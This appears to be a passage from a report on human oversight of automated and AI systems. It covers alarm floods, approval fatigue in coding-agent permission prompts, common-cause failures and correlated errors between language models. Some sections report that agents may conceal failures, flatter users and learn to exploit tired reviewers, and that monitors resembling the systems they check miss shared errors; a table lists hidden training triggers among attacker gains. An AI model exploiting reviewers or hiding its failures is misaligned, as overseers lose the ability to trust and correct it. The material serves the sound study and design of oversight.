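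People whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose automation kept changing in reliability caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures regardless of how reliable the automation was.

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less because it has usually been right. The second experiment suggests that it has more to do with divided attention than with laziness. A person doing three tasks at once neglects the one that seems to be running well without them. The same applies to operators at the water utility, because every request they answer draws their attention away from functions that appear to be fine.

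In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" because someone who rarely looks at a reliable gauge may be using their time well, even though they will still miss the occasional failure. In their view, a researcher who claims complacency has to show that the person looked less often than would have been best. This seems right, and it changes the remedy. Telling operators to be more careful won't help if they already divide their time sensibly. The utility has to reduce the competing work or make the failure easier to see.

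### Losing the picture, and losing the skill

Situation awareness is the knowledge of what a system is doing, what that means, and what it is likely to do next. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a condition for any safe handover from an AI system to a person. Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose routes in a navigation task with varying amounts of help from a simulated expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide unaided and understood the situation less well, although they remembered the raw information about as well as the others. They had apparently read the data without working out what it meant. The loss was smaller under partial automation, where people still made some of the choices.

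Skill disappears more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator the parts they couldn't automate, along with the duty to take over in an emergency. Taking over requires practised skill and a good sense of how the process behaves. People get both by running the process themselves, and automation takes that practice away. She added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors never acquire them. She cited research on industrial operators to support her argument but ran no experiment of her own.

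The most discussed recent evidence is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

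The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could account for some of it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching hard, which could come back faster.

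### When every alarm sounds at once

Alarms should relieve operators of constant watching, but too many can overwhelm them. In older control rooms, every alarm needed a lamp, a wire and a place on the panel, so engineers often had to remove an old alarm to add a new one. Digital control systems removed that limit in the 1980s. An engineer could add an alarm by typing in a value, and some set them out of habit at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range. The usual response to an accident or a safety review was to add more alarms.

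An *alarm flood* happens when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The best-known case, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, came before the digital systems. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the control system was telling the valve to open, so when it went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

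The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The operators' training also contributed to their mistakes. It had taught them to worry about too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They were already misreading the plant, and could hardly correct themselves using an alarm panel on which almost everything was lit.

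The refinery explosion at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994 had a similar pattern. A lightning storm disrupted the plant in the morning, and staff tried for about five hours to keep it running. One valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The Health and Safety Executive (1997), the British regulator, reported that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. At the water utility's 3 minutes per request, those alarms would have taken nearly 14 hours to handle. Most of the plant's alarms carried a high priority, so the ranking didn't help the operators choose between them, and no screen gave an overview of the process.

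Industry guidance now sets limits on alarms for each operator. The main documents are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation.

| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in normal running | Fewer than 1 alarm per 10 minutes | About 6 an hour, or 150 a day |
| Most an operator can manage | About 1 per 5 minutes | About 12 an hour, or 300 a day |
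| Very likely unacceptable | More than 1 a minute | No separate figure |
| After a major upset | Up to 10 in the first 10 minutes is manageable, over 100 is excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes counts as a flood, which should occupy less than 1% of the time |

The limits rest mainly on industrial experience. An important source was *The Management of Alarm Systems* (1998), for which Bransby and Jenkinson visited plants on behalf of the Health and Safety Executive and asked operators about their alarms. The limits therefore reflect what operators found tolerable and what well-run plants achieved, not experiments that counted missed faults at each alarm rate, so operators at a plant that meets them may still miss an important alarm.

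They are still a useful check on the staffing calculation. The utility's 30 requests an hour would give two operators 15 each, which is over the ISA limit. Three operators would get 10 each and four would get 7.5. The comparison is loose, because the utility counts questions and approvals as requests, but it supports the same staffing as the queueing formula.

### AI agents that ask for permission

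Many AI agents ask for approval before they act. A coding agent, for instance, asks its user for permission to run a command or change a file, and a developer may see hundreds of these requests in a session.

The AI company Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which cover its coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Such high rates could mean that people no longer read the prompts.

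The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careful. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unwanted. A careless one rejects 30 at random and on average catches 0.3 of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous and what share of those each reviewer approved.

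Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

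Anthropic had an interest in human review doing badly, because it used the result to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check it had built. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer guarding a company's live database would presumably look harder. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because the commands were meant to be obvious.

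Fatigue explains fewer of the missed commands than the term "approval fatigue" implies. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, before they had much time to tire, and the miss rate rose by 12 percentage points later. Most of the misses must have another cause, such as prompts that are hard to interpret or the expectation that a command from a coding tool will be safe.

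People do better when the prompts are easier to judge and trouble is more common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action, each described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of the seven. They let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but let it announce publicly that the user was travelling only 21%. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since an unrequested phone call isn't necessarily harmful, but more than a third of these participants also allowed the assistant to delete an old timesheet permanently or read private messages.

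Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when needed. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons partly support Anthropic's interpretation, because they show that the users who interrupted were paying attention to the work, but they don't show that those users would notice a dangerous command.

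People who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions too readily. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Actions need their own check because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others did. This may be because heavier users run into more incidents, but the finding gives little reason to expect awareness training to solve the problem.

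In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Such approvals are weak evidence of whether the user trusts the agent, so it may be a mistake to design a product that treats them as consent to ask less often.

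### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them. In their account, users have to pursue a goal and check the agent at the same time, while it produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read, so they fall back on quick judgements and approve by habit. With long use, they argue, users begin to lose the critical thinking and expertise that checking requires. They add that if the developer treats approvals as a sign of success, further training can favour whatever a tired person approves, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

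The first two steps have good support from the data on permission prompts and from the complacency experiments, in which people neglected the automated task when they had others to do.

The evidence for long-term decay is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish study, which measured how well doctors found growths by themselves after working with AI, not how well they checked the AI's findings. They also cite, as initial evidence, a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is fairly different from supervising an agent. The route-planning experiment by Endsley and Kiris shows a loss of awareness within a session, which people can recover from once they are working again. None of these studies followed people who supervised agents for months and tested their checking before and after. Bainbridge's argument makes long-term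 decay a reasonable expectation, but nobody has yet measured it in this setting.

The last step is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop. They cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that some agents conceal their own failures, but no cited study shows a deployed agent that has learned to exploit a tired reviewer. A developer can guard against this loop by auditing a sample of approvals before training on them.

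They also answer some objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that understanding an explanation takes the same abilities that are under strain, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The reply about search engines is the weaker of the two, because the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users looks like partial adaptation.

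If reviewers already miss most planted dangers in the first part of a session, the requests need redesigning whether or not the reviewers are also losing their skills.

### Fewer and better requests

An alarm should require the operator to act. The utility can write down what the operator should do about each alarm and prompt, and send those that need no action to a log. If a quarter of the utility's requests need no action and take as long to handle as the rest, removing them leaves 22.5 an hour. With three operators, the share that waits over 5 minutes then falls from 1.9% to 0.5%. The reduction in prompts can be larger for coding agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands automatically inside a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage, cuts prompts by 84%.

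Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily improve their answers to the remaining ones. In Yan's experiment, one group had an AI model approve the routine actions and saw only 10 prompts, yet they approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who saw all 18. A third group wrote their own standing rules. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, received 10.9 prompts on average, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided everything. Writing the rules took up much of the time they saved. All three groups felt highly in control. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might still help over a full working day.

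Cutting alarms also takes engineering time, and it can remove useful warnings, like the e-mails that Knight Capital's staff left unread. Someone who understands the process has to review each alarm before moving it to a log.

Grouping alarms that share a cause would have helped at Milford Haven, where many of the alarms came from one disturbance spreading through the plant. If a power failure stops eight pumps, the operator needs one message with the eight pumps listed under it. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. There is some indirect evidence that people look harder at larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission prompts. However, users can reject a plan just because they prefer another. The agent may also depart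 from a plan after the user approves it, and experienced developers tend to assume that it won't. In a control room, the main danger of grouping is that it hides a second, unrelated fault, so the display should separately show any alarm that the suspected cause can't explain.

Ranking requests by how much of the intervention window remains shortens the wait for urgent ones and barely delays the rest. If leaks make up a tenth of the utility's requests and always go first, their average wait with two operators falls from 3.9 minutes to about 1 minute, while other requests wait 4.2 minutes. With three operators, the average wait for leaks falls only from 28 seconds to 15. The method fails if too many requests are marked urgent, as too many alarms were at Milford Haven. EEMUA 191 suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority. Functions also shouldn't rank their own requests, because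 a faulty function may get the urgency wrong.

Reserving approval for irreversible actions cuts the number of requests the most. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask for approval about 8 times. Dangerous requests would also make up a larger share of all requests, which should help people spot them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

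Deciding which actions are irreversible is difficult. An action that looks harmless, such as reading a file, can have irreversible consequences if the file contains a password and the agent then sends it elsewhere. Anthropic's estimate came from its own model, which classified each action without information about the wider system. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences, using a set chosen to include hard cases. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools in categories that a user had forbidden, and Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself. The utility has only 60 functions, so engineers can sort them by hand.

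### Showing evidence

An approval request should show what the action will do and the evidence for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned approvals off, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

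The light at Three Mile Island had the same defect. It showed the operators what the control system had ordered, not the valve's position. A request to isolate a leak should therefore include pressure readings from both ends of the pipe, the flow, and the number of homes that would lose water. At least one of the readings should come from a sensor that the AI function doesn't control. Otherwise the operator can only check whether the request is consistent with the function's own data.

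None of these studies compared the same requests with and without such evidence, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Reading the evidence also takes extra time. With three operators, one more minute per request raises late starts to the 13% calculated earlier, which is a good reason to remove unnecessary requests first.

Showing people evidence can also lead them to agree too readily. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to counter this, such as having people make their own decision before seeing the AI's. People followed wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they liked the most effective versions least. Doing this for every request would be exhausting, but the utility could use it for the few approvals that can cut off thousands of homes. An operator would mark the suspected burst on a map before seeing the function's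 answer.

### Breaks and manual practice

Mackworth also tried alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and detection held up. *Rest Is Best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) found that a break restored performance more than a change of task did. Sending operators out of the room may therefore help more than moving them between screens, but it requires more staff. If each operator rests for half an hour after every two hours at the desk, keeping four at work takes five people on each shift, and filling the fifth position around the clock takes about 4.2 more full-time employees. Each change of operator also requires a handover, in which the new person can miss something the old one was watching. Staggering the breaks so that only one operator changes at a time limits that risk.

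The most useful evidence on manual skill comes from aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and progressively switched off the automation. The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out the next step, and recognising instrument failures. This suggests the utility's operators should practise diagnosis at least as much as turning valves. They could plan the pumps for a few hours without the AI's schedule, or work out from raw readings whether a dosing pump or its sensor has failed.

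The study measured which skills had faded, but not how much practice would restore them, so any timetable is a guess. One four-hour session a month for each of 17 operators would take 68 hours a month, or about 40% of one full-time job. Most of this practice belongs in a simulator. Operators can safely practise pump scheduling on the real network because mistakes take hours to matter, but they should not practise chlorine dosing on water that people are about to drink.

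## Finding the causes that can disable several functions at once

The staffing calculation for the water utility assumed that functions fail independently, so that requests rarely arrive together. People make the same assumption when they install a backup and expect it to work after the main system has failed. A *common cause* is one fault, dependency or attack that makes several functions fail together, and it can disable a backup along with the function it protects. Two chlorine controllers in separate cabinets offer no protection against a power cut if one circuit feeds both cabinets. (A failure can also spread from one function to another through their connections, which calls for different defences.)

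### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The largest recent example was caused by an update from CrowdStrike, a US security company, and involved no AI or attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside the operating system to watch for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small file with new rules for recognising attacks. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules used 21 input values, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read outside the memory set aside for the list, and Windows crashed.

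CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many could not stay on long enough to receive the corrected file, so staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Airlines, banks and emergency call centres lost services. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined, though CrowdStrike disputes their methods.

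CrowdStrike had an automated checker for such files, but the checker also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the missing value had never mattered. As a precaution, some customers ran an older version of Falcon on some of their machines, but this setting delayed only new versions of the program, not new rule files. A backup server one version behind received the same file as the main server and crashed too.

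Falcon also runs on Apple and Linux machines, and those kept working. A hospital with a spare Linux server for an essential service would have had a working backup, while ten spare Windows servers running Falcon might all have crashed.

### Listing what the functions share

Someone responsible for many functions can look for shared dependencies in advance by listing each function's model, supplier, cloud service, network, data feed, credentials, update channel and maintainers, then marking every entry that two or more functions share. The list should include backups and automatic shut-offs, because they are useful only if they survive the original fault. It should also include the operators' screens, telephones and remote controls.

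Here is part of such a list for the water utility, with invented entries. An asterisk marks a shared entry.

| | Chlorine dosing | Chlorine shut-off | Pump scheduling | Leak isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A* | None, fixed logic | Model A* | Model B |
| Supplier | Firm 1* | Firm 3 | Firm 1* | Firm 2 |
| Cloud service | None, runs on site | None | Cloud X* | Cloud X* |
| Network | Plant network* | Direct wire to the valve | Plant network* | Plant network* |
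| Data feed | Chlorine analyser 1* | Chlorine analyser 1* | Reservoir levels | Pressure and flow |
| Credentials | Shared account* | Physical key | Shared account* | Shared account* |
| Update channel | Firm 1, automatic* | Engineer on site | Firm 1, automatic* | Firm 2, automatic |
| Maintainers | Contractor M* | Contractor M* | Utility's own staff | Contractor M* |

The chlorine analyser is the worst entry. If it drifts and reads too low, the AI system raises the dose to compensate. The shut-off has its own logic and its own wire, but it relies on the same analyser, so it receives a normal reading and leaves the outlet open when it should close it. A second analyser, connected only to the shut-off, fixes this.

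The leak isolation function comes from another supplier, but it is not independent of pump scheduling because both use the same cloud service. One account can also command all three AI functions. The utility can give each function its own account at almost no cost. Replacing the cloud service is harder, so the utility should find out how each function behaves without it.

For each shared item marked with an asterisk, the utility should ask what happens if the item stops working, and what happens if it keeps working but supplies wrong data or instructions. Engineers tend to prepare for a stop because it is easy to imagine. Wrong data can be worse, since every function may appear to work normally while acting on it.

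The utility's own records may not show that Firm 1 and Firm 2 rent computers from the same cloud company or build on the same underlying model. It has to ask them, preferably in the contract, and should also ask to be told when the answer changes. The utility should also record shared power supplies, clocks and cooling, although people rarely think of them as part of an AI system.

### Robotaxis in Wuhan

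On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began stopping in traffic lanes in Wuhan, in central China. Traffic police said the first stops occurred at 20:57 and reported no injuries, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 taxis had stopped, in a video cited by a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

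The police attributed the stop to a "system failure", but called the finding preliminary and gave no details. Two days after the stop, the trade outlet Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that unnamed experts suspected a broken communication link. In July, the ifeng column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this had triggered a fallback that stopped each car where it was.

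A lost connection is a plausible explanation. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* reports that nearly 60 Cruise cars in San Francisco lost contact with the company's servers on a single day in June 2022, in one of at least four such outages in about two months. But a faulty software update or a mistaken stop command from a central server would have looked much the same from the street, and the police finding is compatible with all three causes.

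Whatever the cause was, it affected many cars at once, and the arrangements for helping passengers couldn't cope. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reported that one passenger saw a message saying staff would arrive in 5 minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Others stayed inside because traffic was passing on both sides, so stopping is a poor safe state for dozens of cars on an elevated ring road. Internet Info Agency reported that customer service lines were unreachable for long periods while the app still showed the trips as normal.

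China then suspended new licences for Level 4 cars, which drive without a person ready to take over, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). A mandatory safety standard was already being prepared. According to the ifeng column, the June draft required a vehicle's own systems to choose a reasonable course of action when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

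China published the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Tang (2026), in *读懂自动驾驶系统安全新国标*, says that a Level 4 car in difficulty must move to a safe area and stop where it doesn't obstruct traffic. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text but doesn't give the wording, so the June clause may have changed. Internet Info Agency reported that the draft gave already approved models until 1 August 2028 to comply, which could leave current cars under the old rules for almost two more years.

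If the cloud explanation is right, the requirement addresses the cause well. A car that can leave the road without help no longer depends on the connection for its safety, which is better than adding a second connection that might fail in the same outage. But if the fault was in the driving software, the requirement would help less, because the car needs that same software to pull over, and every car in a fleet normally runs the same version. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the standard also makes carmakers manage risks from their supply chains. A list of shared dependencies would be a sensible part of that work.

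### What an attacker gains from a shared entry

An attacker can look for a shared dependency that an accident would hit only by chance. The list of shared dependencies therefore also shows where a single break-in would do the most damage.

| Shared entry | What an attacker gains by compromising it | A way to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One misleading input, or one hidden trigger planted in training, can work on every function that uses the model | Put fixed limits outside the model |
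| Supplier | Its staff's access to all its customers, and the power to change or withdraw the service | Keep a version that runs without the supplier |
| Cloud service | The ability to stop functions, read their data or alter their instructions | Run the most urgent functions on site |
| Network | The ability to block or change commands, and to hide alarms from operators | Wire shut-offs directly |
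| Data feed | Control over what functions do without breaking into any of them | Give each safeguard its own sensor |
| Credentials | The power to issue commands that look legitimate | Use a separate account for each function |
| Update channel | The ability to run the attacker's own program on every machine | Update one function at a time, days apart |
| Maintainers | Physical access, trusted laptops and knowledge of the overrides | Have different people maintain a function and its backup |

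Update channels are especially valuable to attackers because customers install what arrives through them. In 2020, attackers hid a back door in an update of Orion, a network management program by the US company SolarWinds. The update carried SolarWinds' digital signature, so it passed through customers' defences. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then chose a much smaller number to break into.

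Delaying an update can leave open a vulnerability that attackers already know about. The utility could install urgent security fixes within hours on the pump scheduler, where there is time to correct a mistake, and a day later on the chlorine controller.

### How much a backup is worth

The utility can't remove every shared dependency, so it needs to know how far each one reduces the value of a backup. The usual tool is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for nuclear safety systems. It divides the failures of each copy into two groups. A fraction, *beta* (β), comes from causes that strike all copies together, and the rest strike each copy independently. If each of two copies fails with probability *p* when needed, then

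P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)<sup>2</sup>

Suppose that two backups each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that 5% of each backup's failures come from causes that disable both (a beta of 5%). These common causes alone disable the pair with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 times in a million. Coinciding independent failures add 0.00095 squared, or 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, so the pair fails about 51 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

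| Beta | Two backups both fail, per million demands | Three backups all fail, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third copy barely helps once beta is above zero. The model exaggerates this a little because it assumes that a common cause always disables every copy, when in practice one of three may keep working. More detailed models allow for that, but the practical advice is still to reduce beta rather than add a third copy. With a beta of 5%, halving beta reduces joint failures from 51 to 26 in a million, while adding a third copy reduces them only to 50.

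### Where beta comes from

For pumps, valves and diesel generators, engineers estimate beta from operating records by counting the failures that hit one copy and the events that hit both. Suppose a plant with pairs of pumps has recorded 38 single failures and one event that disabled both pumps of a pair. That makes 40 pump failures, two of which had a common cause, so beta is 2/40, or 5%. Without the double event the estimate would be zero, and with a second one it would be 4/42, or 9.5%. Common-cause events are rare, so most estimates rest on only a few, and analysts pool data from many plants to make the estimates more stable.

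When records are lacking, engineers use checklists. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, they give a system points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and separate maintenance, then convert the score into a beta between 0.5% and 10%. This method covers hardware failures but not mistakes in a program's design, which are the greater worry with AI.

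Two identical programs given the same input make the same mistake, whereas two identical pumps wear out at different times. For errors of judgement, beta between two copies of the same model is therefore close to 100%. Two copies of a language model may give different answers because they choose their words partly at random, but copies that share a misunderstanding will often repeat it. Running the dosing model on two computers protects the utility if one computer breaks, but not if the model misreads an unusual analyser signal.

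Beta between different models is harder to estimate. Operators of AI systems have few recorded failures to count, and an update can make the old record irrelevant. Beta also depends on conditions. Two models that usually fail separately may fail together in a flood unlike any in their training data, which is when a backup matters most. Using a single figure of 5% taken from pump data would imply that beta is known far more precisely than it is. It is safer to repeat the calculation with 5%, 50% and 100% and see whether the plan still holds.

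### Programs that different people wrote

If copies share their mistakes, the natural remedy is to have different people build the backup. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this remedy in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who worked separately. Each student wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more cases.

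The 27 programs were individually reliable. On average, each failed on about 700 of the million cases, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson's counts also give a rough equivalent of beta. When one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same case about 2% of the time. Identical copies would always have failed together, and independent programs would have done so well under 0.1% of the time. Designing the programs separately therefore prevented most joint failures, but left far more than if the programs had failed independently. In a companion study, Knight and Leveson found that majority votes among three programs failed 19 times less often on average than a single program. If the programs had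 failed independently, the votes would have failed several hundred times less often.

One reason independently written programs fail together is that some inputs are harder for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the consequences in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and every program fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 cases. Two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, or 100 in a million, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent.

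Critics, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had championed the technique, objected that a more disciplined development process would have prevented many of the shared faults. The experiment also used a single small task and student programmers, so another group might well have obtained a figure other than 2%. The explanation that programmers tend to fail on the same hard cases is more general, and it gives little reason to expect any group of programmers to make truly independent errors.

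### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Developers of language models have more in common than the students did, since they train on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

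| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Added by sharing a company | 2 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

Two of the Meta models tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one appears to build on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A utility using one product from each company would have been relying on practically the same model twice.

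These percentages differ from beta, which measures how often a second model fails when the first does. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Their figure is still useful when two models check each other and an alarm sounds if they disagree. If both are wrong on 4% of questions and agree on 60% of those, the alarm misses errors on 2.4% of all questions. AI monitors have the same problem when they resemble the systems they check.

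The agreement may also partly reflect the test. Some wrong options in a multiple-choice question are more tempting than others, and people fall for the same ones too. Some answer keys are also wrong. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions in the underlying collection contain errors. A very accurate model makes few real mistakes, so faulty questions could account for a sizeable share of its apparent mistakes. This might partly explain the finding that more accurate models err more alike, though probably not the whole gap between 60% and 33%.

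In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues also let 20 firms each screen applicants with a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had selected applicants independently. Some of that overlap is justified, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly at every firm. The rest shows how the same misjudgement can recur across organisations that believe they have chosen different systems.

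In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

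The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors can't establish that they share misjudgements, because all three models face the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 or 1. If two forecasters guessed independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on events of which half come true, their errors by this definition would have a correlation of 0.86. Better evidence of shared misjudgement is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

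All the models named here are old by 2026 standards, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for this year's leading models. The trend Kim and colleagues found suggests that newer models have a larger proportion of their errors in common. Newer models should also make fewer errors on the same questions, so the number of joint failures could rise or fall.

### What a second supplier buys

A second supplier protects well against problems confined to one company, such as an outage, a faulty update, a stolen password or a contract dispute. It loses this advantage if both suppliers use the same cloud service or the operator reaches both through one account. For the water utility's leak isolation function, using separate accounts and cloud services for the two suppliers would make the existing second supplier much more useful.

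Using models from different companies gives weaker protection against shared misjudgement. On Helm, two average models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with about 62% for two from the same company. An alarm for disagreement would catch about 40% of the joint errors if the companies differed and about 38% if they didn't. The gain is larger on HuggingFace, where sharing both a company and a base architecture adds about 14 points to a starting level of 40%. Neither result shows how often the second model would have been right when the first was wrong, which is the main reason to buy a second model. A utility can measure this by running both models on its own past incidents and counting joint failures.

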